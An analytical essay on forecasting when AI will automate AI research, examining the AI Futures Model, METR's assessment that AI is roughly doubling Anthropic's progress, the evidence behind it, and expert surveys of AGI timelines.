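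By then Lifland had published a revised version, on 8 June, which let the rate of shortening vary and analyzed how much the accelerating curve mattered. His dates became noticeably but not greatly later, and he still thought there was a substantial probability of superhuman coders by 2027. titotal thought most of the objections also applied to the new version.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that modelling supported a date around 2027, since an unexplained 10% accounted for much of the early probability. But it doesn't show that superhuman coders are far away, because Jurkovic's requirement would still be met in late 2028 with steady 4.5-month doublings and no help from AI.

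### The replacement model

The group rebuilt its calculation in December 2025 as the AI Futures Model. The horizon now depends on effective compute rather than simply on the date. Effective compute rises as companies buy more chips and improve their software. Software improves faster as AI takes over coding and gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Progress in the model therefore slows if companies run short of money for chips or if AI turns out to be little help with research.

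The group also replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, the AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers. Isshiki (一色, 2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"), gives the new central dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The article attributes the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, which it says the older model had left out. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the group's own account, puts more weight on the smaller speed-up the group now expected from AI before full automation.

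The new model still used a time horizon to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. Because this method had weaknesses, Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives in August 2026, one based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they preferred, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies.

The simplest uplift calculation assumes that uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Suppose AI makes engineers 3 times as fast today and an Automated Coder would make them 33 times as fast. The excess over 1 has to grow from 2 to 32, which is four doublings, or 20 months if each takes five months. The calculation still depends on an unknown, the uplift instead of the horizon, but people in the companies can at least try to estimate the uplift now.

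Each forecaster weighted the three methods by judgment, and the dates moved slightly earlier. Lifland and colleagues also lowered their probability of very fast progress after automation, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. They estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. Less than three months later, they judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

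### Where 1.7 comes from

The November post rests mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7, meaning that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, which had the earliest dates, implied less than a 4% chance of a figure that high in November 2026.

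The inference relies on two of METR's estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes one of them, that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original pace of 1 gives 1.72. If the contributions multiply instead of adding, the result is 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. Both round to 1.7, so the inference's main weakness is not in the arithmetic.

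The inputs are much less certain. METR's 95% interval for the 1.9 is 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls when METR includes other companies' models. The table repeats the first calculation for each figure, keeping the 80% fixed.

| Measured acceleration | Part due to AI, at 80% |
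|---|---|
| 1.9, the main estimate | 1.7 |
| 1.5 to 2.8, its 95% interval | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| 1.4, with other companies' models included | 1.3 |

If AI's share were 50%, the main estimate would be 1.45. Also, the 1.9 is an average over a year, while the 80% describes the end of that year. If progress sped up during the year, the current figure could be higher than 1.7.

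An overall figure of 1.7 implies that AI is helping researchers far more than 1.7-fold, because progress comes partly from more computing power, which AI hadn't sped up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considered a case where AI doubles the overall pace. If software used to supply half of the growth, it must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If it supplied two thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

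Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so that the pace rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times faster then requires a four- to ninefold boost to labour. Because faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, she guessed that the boost needed today is about tenfold. She called this guess very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labour counted for a third instead of a half, the same speed-up would require an 8- to 27-fold boost, before any allowance for harder discoveries.

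### From 1.7 to 2027

The group used several methods to estimate from this evidence when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. A SAR is roughly an AI that a company would keep over the world's best human researchers if it had to choose.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
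| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does at each level of independence | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that give 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These results are less independent than they seem. Most of them start from Anthropic's measurements or its employees' impressions, so if Anthropic's progress looks faster than it is, nearly all of them will be too early. The date from Davidson's model also depends on whether AI can keep accelerating progress by improving software, without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

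Still, the simple extrapolations deserve more attention than the filtered model. A reader can see what each one assumes, and most of them leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they should err toward later dates. The group acknowledges that the staff reports may err in the other direction, because people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them.

Research taste still has no unit that outsiders can check. The forecast depends on how good AI's research taste was in September 2026 and how good it must be for SAR. In the middle filtered run, AI's taste already matched a median human researcher's by that date, but this is the model's output rather than a test result.

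### What filtering can show

To filter the model, the group keeps its ranges for all the inputs, runs the model many times, discards the runs that don't match the observed acceleration, and looks at when SAR arrives in the rest. This is a standard way to update on evidence, and it is useful here because the surviving runs show which combinations of inputs could produce an acceleration of 1.7 and how automation might change the pace afterwards.

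But the observation was unlikely under the model. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs from Kokotajlo's distribution would reach 1.7 by November. Those runs have unusual inputs, such as rapid growth in research taste, so their forecasts depend on the extremes of ranges that the forecasters chose with ordinary cases in mind. Filtering also can't add a mechanism that the model lacks. If Anthropic sped up for a reason that isn't in the equations, all the runs that match 1.7 do so for the wrong reason, and their forecasts of later progress may be wrong.

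The February date is fragile, since SAR arrived later when the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is already fast, because the excess over 1 grows from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 100 days. The typical run that matched only the November figure was growing even faster.

The surprise is also a reason to question the measurement. Suppose someone fully trusted the August model and so gave an acceleration of 1.7 or more a 4% chance. If METR's findings are ten times as likely when the acceleration is that high as when it isn't, the odds go from 4:96 to 40:96, and this person should now give it a 29% chance. The filtered model treats it as certain. Anyone who uses the February date therefore has to trust METR's estimate much more than the model, which makes it odd to rely on the same model for what happens next.

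A forecaster who already doubted the model should move further away from it. For example, someone who gave the model a 90% probability of being right, and gave 10% to a rival under which the observation was 30% likely, should now give the model about 55%.

Lifland and colleagues offered several explanations of why the model was wrong, but they called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusions. They also warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. In December, the group had moved its dates later because it expected less help from AI than before, and METR's estimate contradicts that expectation. The original *AI 2027* forecast may have been closer on how much AI would help, but it relied partly on a curve that would have given early dates whatever the data.

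### Responses to the November forecast

Before METR's report, Kokotajlo gave even odds that SAR would come before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. All the forecasters in the group now think 2027 is likely. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he writes that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If the companies' statements were good evidence, the group should have made the change earlier, and if they were not, a report based largely on one company's internal data should also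 be treated with caution. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much".

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the evidence strongly supports earlier full automation of AI research, because AI is both better at research than he had realised and improving faster. He changed his mind less about whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards without more computing power.

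That depends on a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his view of the link from labour to effort only slightly. A roughly twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments stops AI from helping much, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers might not find them without bigger training runs. As for the link from effort to better AI, some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning and not from extra effort, which suggests that a given amount of research had become more productive. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should put more weight on that explanation,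 since something else must then account for the faster progress.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in practice, the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. The April 2025 model used the same 80% standard, so his argument directly challenges its curve. It challenges the November forecast less, because that forecast is based on the pace of progress at a different company. Naam says he used hardly any Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published comparable detail. If it did, outsiders could check whether its agents are more reliable on real research than OpenAI's, or whether its capability index rises quickly while its agents still fail at long tasks.

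The filtered model gives the earliest date. Half of the runs that match 1.7 in November reach SAR by the end of February 2027, and the runs that also match 1.2 in May take longer. If there is still no AI in March 2027 that Anthropic would choose over all its researchers, the simple extrapolations to late 2027 will hardly be affected. The forecasts assume that companies won't deliberately slow down. If they do, a missed date will be little evidence of whether the forecasters were right.

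## Evidence from inside AI companies

The November forecasts are based on METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which outsiders used the company's records to estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop the speed-up soon.

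METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, measures of algorithmic efficiency, counts of code, staff surveys, and documents on research AI had done by itself. It also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and some topics were off limits in the interviews.

METR had not expected to find much acceleration. Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a large speed-up would require some other input to grow enormously. The team changed its mind after seeing the data, which makes its conclusion somewhat more credible than if it had expected acceleration.

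### What METR measured and what it judged

METR's findings differ a lot in how firmly the evidence supports them.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Calculated from Anthropic's capability index |
| Faster growth in training computation did not cause this | Company records; METR is confident |
| Models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising | Judgment of most of the team |
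| AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% | A guess, with substantial uncertainty |
| No major bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | Judgment; METR is not confident |

The 1.9 figure is the closest to a plain measurement. Anthropic's index is its own version of Epoch's and includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

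Outsiders can't reproduce this figure because it includes models they have never used. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of these, known as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

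The ratio also depends on the pace of progress in the earlier period. METR gives reasons to think Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The ratio drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make 1.9 too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, in which case 1.4 could be misleading.

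Even a correct index measures only tasks whose answers a computer or a language model can grade, and scores on many of those tasks are approaching the maximum. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up, but similarly warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

But the index can also miss improvements that matter for research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, versus 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't train it in a broad range of skills. If so, a forecaster who looked only at the index would have missed most of what made the model useful.

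The 80% has much weaker support. METR could rule out faster growth in training computation, but that leaves other explanations, such as better training methods that people would have found anyway. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. It also says the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but that doesn't show that a doubling happened, and METR calls the staff's answers hard to interpret.

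Measuring the acceleration directly would require something like an experiment in which some of Anthropic's teams worked without AI for months. Nobody has run one, and a company competing with other AI developers has little reason to. The acceleration factor of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used in its forecasts therefore combines a measurement with a guess, and better benchmark data would improve only the measurement.

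Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". If the acceleration is real, it came before AI had taken over the central work. That is evidence against the view that AI would have little effect until it could replace researchers, but it doesn't show how soon AI will replace them.

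### A conclusion without its evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

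Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions, said they involved a trade-off between letting others check METR's work and increasing the risks METR is worried about, and that the company was still weighing it. In the same statement, quoted by ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy. That analysis would be most useful if it gave figures for stages of research that METR couldn't discuss, but Anthropic's reasons for redacting them would still apply.

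Outsiders can compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately in only one case, its August risk report, because METR read both versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differ. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

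The public wording left readers with a firmer impression than Anthropic's own researchers had, though it was defensible because the central estimate was below two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

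When readers can't see the grounds for METR's conclusion, how much they should change their estimate depends on how likely METR would have been to reach the same conclusion if it were false. Suppose a reader had given a 20% chance that AI was making Anthropic's progress at least 1.5 times as fast, and thinks METR would report this 80% of the time if it were true. The table shows how likely the reader should consider it after the report.

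| Chance METR would report it anyway if it were false | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 29% |

People who haven't seen the full evidence can't judge it directly, so they have to estimate the first column from METR's competence and incentives. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed two other complications. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

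It is unclear whether these pressures would lead an evaluator who wanted to keep Anthropic's goodwill to report a higher or a lower number. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. The same evidence could bring regulation, and it also supported the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down.

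METR also disclosed that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not reached a conclusion on that question, and it doesn't bear directly on the speed-up, but dropping the check shows that the company could still narrow what outsiders examined.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That's possible, since METR says the removed evidence was the most informative, but informative evidence can also make a team less certain. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and its staff still disagree with one another. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let someone outside the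 company test the unpublished case without making it public.

Davidson and the AI Futures forecasters changed their views after reading the same METR assessment, so their agreement adds little evidence that its estimates are correct. Their reasoning about what follows from the estimates can still be valuable. The redactions weaken forecasts more than they weaken the estimate of today's pace. A reader can accept on METR's word that Anthropic is moving twice as fast, but whether it will keep accelerating depends on the bottlenecks, and Anthropic removed most of the analysis of them.

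### Asking the staff

The largest reported productivity gains come from informal polls of Anthropic employees on the company's Slack. Users of its most capable internal model said that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive in October, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company.

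The second problem can be large. Suppose a researcher spends 60% of the week on work that AI speeds up 12-fold and 40% on meetings, waiting for experiments and deciding what to try. The first part now takes 5% of a week, so everything the researcher used to do in a week takes 45% of one. The researcher is 2.2 times as fast overall, and the company may gain less if many people are waiting for the same chips.

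People also misjudge how much AI helps with the tasks themselves. In a randomised trial in 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well (METR, 2025). METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

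The trial does not justify dismissing every report of large gains, though it is often used that way. If "20% faster" means taking 20% less time, the developers thought their tasks took 0.8 times as long when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overrated AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated by the same factor, they would still be eight times as productive. The tools in the trial were also much weaker, and developers may gain less from AI on a project they already know thoroughly. The trial does show that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps, so their impressions need checking against other evidence.

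In February, METR (2026) reported follow-up data suggesting that AI had become more helpful to developers. METR didn't consider the size of the gain reliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. If the developers who benefit most refuse to work without AI, or withhold the tasks where it helps most, results from the remaining tasks will understate how much AI helps. Trials like this may therefore become harder to run well as AI tools improve.

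Another difficulty is that AI changes which tasks people do. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and conducted 53 longer interviews. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help would not have been done otherwise. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand. Measured by time, that is almost a 50-fold speed-up. But if the chart was worth only half an hour of the researcher's time, nobody would have made it by hand, and the gain is threefold.

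METR (2026) therefore asked the 349 technical workers it surveyed between February and April how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much time they saved. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gives reasons to doubt even that. Most respondents worked outside the leading AI companies and used weaker models than Anthropic's staff had by October. Those differences probably explain part of the gap between 2 and 12, but nobody knows how much.

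METR had objected to Anthropic's use of such surveys before it began its own assessment. In February, Anthropic had cited a staff survey in a report on the risks of its models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and pointed to its earlier research on how poorly people answer questions of this kind. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* repeated these criticisms after taking into account the changes Anthropic planned to make.

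The survey problems also affect METR's November conclusion. METR was in a better position than Anthropic had been in February because it had interviews, code counts and much other evidence besides self-reports. But in the public version, a large part of the support for attributing the speed-up to AI comes from staff reports, which deserve little weight if the May criticism is right.

### From code to research speed

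Output can be measured without asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued from this figure that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa said that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no one besides Kwa had.

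The argument is easiest to follow in a simple model where research output is the square root of code multiplied by all other work:

Research output = √(code × other work)

If coding and other work are equally important, an eightfold rise in code with no change in other work raises research output by a factor of √8, or about 2.83, which fits Kwa's conclusion. If coding counts for only a third, the factor is the cube root of 8, or 2, and if it counts for a quarter, the factor is about 1.7.

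Kwa also assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase is fourfold rather than eightfold, and the gain in the first model falls to 2. METR's own research gives some reason to doubt the assumption, since its *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a well-known coding benchmark. Anthropic counted only merged code, so a person or a program had accepted it, but reviewers may approve more when there is eight times as much to read.

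One of Kwa's readers considered a stricter bottleneck, in which each project needs as much non-coding work as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, even instantaneous coding would let them finish only twice as many projects, and so produce only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that the bottleneck is weaker than this or that much of the extra code does little for research. Another reader suggested that extra code could do little because AI lets a company test more product ideas, but people there find good ones about as often as before.

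When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by less than they do, because it also depends on computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast if every researcher worked four times as fast. The 1.75 figure is roughly the researchers' speed-up raised to the power 0.4. The table extrapolates from Redwood's single estimate by applying the same power to other estimates.

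| Estimate of how much faster staff work | Speed-up of staff | Implied speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood's own guess, for Claude Mythos | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Square-root model, with eightfold code output | 2.83 | 1.5 |
| The claim Redwood examined | 4 | 1.75 |
| Slack polls in October | 12 | 2.7 |

By this conversion, an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 requires staff to be almost four times as fast. That is well above Redwood's guess from earlier in the year and far below what Anthropic's employees report. At the time, Redwood thought well-informed employees put the true figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, similarly put the speed-up for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Either AI's help grew very quickly between spring and October, or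 these observers had underestimated it, or METR's 80% is too high.

The conversion from extra research labour to faster progress is disputed. Cotra's calculation, which allowed for discoveries getting harder, required about a tenfold boost to research labour for a similar acceleration. Her conversion makes the employees' 12-fold gain consistent with METR's doubling, whereas under Redwood's, a 12-fold gain would have produced faster progress than METR found. A forecaster who cites the polls as support for METR's estimate should say which conversion they use.

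### The automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does and how independently. The company said Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends on those models being consistent about what counts as leading.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment in which Todd extrapolated the index and found Claude leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027, with something close to full automation plausible by the end of the year. But the index's two published figures fit many curves. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 90% near the end of 2027, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve reaches it around the beginning of February. The remaining work may also be harder to hand over than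 the first 26% was.

A rising share doesn't translate directly into speed either. If all research tasks took equal time and the 26% that Claude leads took no human time, people could finish the rest in 74% of the time, making the company 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up, so automating the last tasks adds far more speed than automating the first. Claude may also help a great deal with work it doesn't lead, in which case the index would understate its effect.

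### Evidence that outsiders can check

If AI is speeding up research, discoveries should eventually become more frequent outside the companies too. In an August 2026 study, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had changed the rate of discovery. METR's *Notes*, which list the study, also include an analysis of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which METR separated people's contributions from those of AI agents.

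Anyone can inspect such records, but they are an indirect test of what happens at Anthropic. The number of discoveries also rises when more people look for them, and outsiders mostly work with weaker models than the company's staff. Anthropic is unlikely to publish its best algorithms, so the most relevant discoveries may never appear in public records. A flat rate of discovery would therefore be weak evidence against METR's estimate. Even if the rate rose, it would not show how much faster AI research itself was moving.

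Outside testers could run a better check if Anthropic releases the unreleased models, or successors trained in the same way. They could then see whether the models' scores on Epoch's public benchmarks have also risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025. If the public trend is much slower, the 1.9 figure is probably due in large part to Anthropic's internal tests. If the two trends agree, the measured part of METR's case will no longer depend on trust, though the 80% figure still will.

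## Asking experts, and having them argue

Most AI researchers have never seen the records that METR saw at Anthropic, but many know things about their own part of the field that published trends don't include. Forecasters try to collect this knowledge by surveying thousands of experts or by paying a few dozen people to argue. The results show what people believe about AI, and they depend heavily on who replies and on the wording of the questions.

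### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. In the first round, in 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of them, about 21%, replied. The 2023 round covered six publication venues and had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) states that almost all the questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022, so readers can compare the forecast dates across rounds. The table gives the year by which the combined answers reached a 50% chance, with the latest figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

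| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for HLMI hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the next year. ChatGPT appeared between the last two rounds and probably explains much of the change. If so, the respondents were reacting to something everyone could see rather than to private knowledge of the field. The date for a 10% chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

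A different team surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019 and also got 2060, but for the slightly easier milestone of machines that can do "every or almost every task" people can do now. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

Researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a date of 2042, but the survey did not come out until September 2026, 21 months later. Their answers predated every model in METR's table of time horizons except GPT-4.

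### How the question changes the answer

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, so it wasn't an accident of one sample. Part of the explanation may be that Grace's team asked about full automation only after respondents had estimated when several particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, would be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgery may think of obstacles that might not occur to someone reading "every task". The team also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but only for HLMI. Some people may also have pictured desk work when they read "tasks" and physical work when they read "occupations". Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

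They also tested a subtler change of wording, asking some respondents for the year in which the chance of HLMI would reach a given level and others for the chance by a given year. In 2016, respondents asked for a year typically put a 50% chance 40 years away, but those asked for the chance within 40 years typically said 30%. Since the team assigned the wordings at random, the two groups' answers should have been about the same. The published dates combine both wordings, so 2047 falls between an earlier date from one and a later date from the other.

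Each respondent gives only three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. To get a single date, analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and there are several defensible ways to do each step. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) is a full report on these choices.

Distant median dates are also unstable because, when the probability rises slowly from year to year, a small change in confidence moves the median a long way. Suppose the combined probability of full automation rises by half a percentage point a year around the median. If everyone becomes ten points more confident, the median comes 20 years closer. If the probability were rising by two points a year, it would come only five years closer. This may be why the date for full automation moved 48 years between 2022 and 2023, while the date for HLMI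 moved 13. Changes in the probabilities are a better measure of how much people changed their minds.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Sarma and colleagues warn that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to take part. An extreme case comes from a public event on AI risk at Harvard, whose organisers adapted a question from the 2023 survey about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The 1,321 researchers who answered the original question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The audience's mean before the event was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to self-selection, though the organisers had also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later. With a 15% response rate, the survey may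 have a milder version of the same problem, and nobody knows whether it would make the forecast dates earlier or later.

### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid some of these problems by going back to the same people. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, and the institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that does two things:

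- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without it, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. This puts the panel's unconditional median in the late 2050s, though the estimate is approximate because it combines group medians. Comparing the panel's 2050 date with a forecast that allows for "never" therefore understates the disagreement by about seven years.

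The institute asked its panellists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, which gives a long-range question a clear way to resolve. But if panellists expect their colleagues to be slow to agree, their answers will be later than their own dates for AGI. A footnote in the same post describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. This is stricter than the definition the panel saw, so it could mislead readers.

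Questions about other panellists are easy to misreport. In 2025 the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. Their average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a probability. But if every expert were sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower, the average would still be 23%, even though none of them thought "rapid" could win a majority. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording after readers, including titotal, pointed this out. A critic of the panel (2025) complained that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, which could lead respondents to treat fast progress as normal.

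Because the panel surveys the same people repeatedly, it shows how much individuals change their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panellists to rate how much AI would matter by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale for technologies, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The best models' time horizons more than tripled over roughly the same months, so most panellists evidently don't regard the time horizon as a measure of how much AI will change society.

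Their other answers are consistent with this. The median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, twenty years before AGI. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach that success rate by 2028. Someone who extends METR's trend to AGI would have to explain why so many people who accept most of the trend expect decades more work before AGI.

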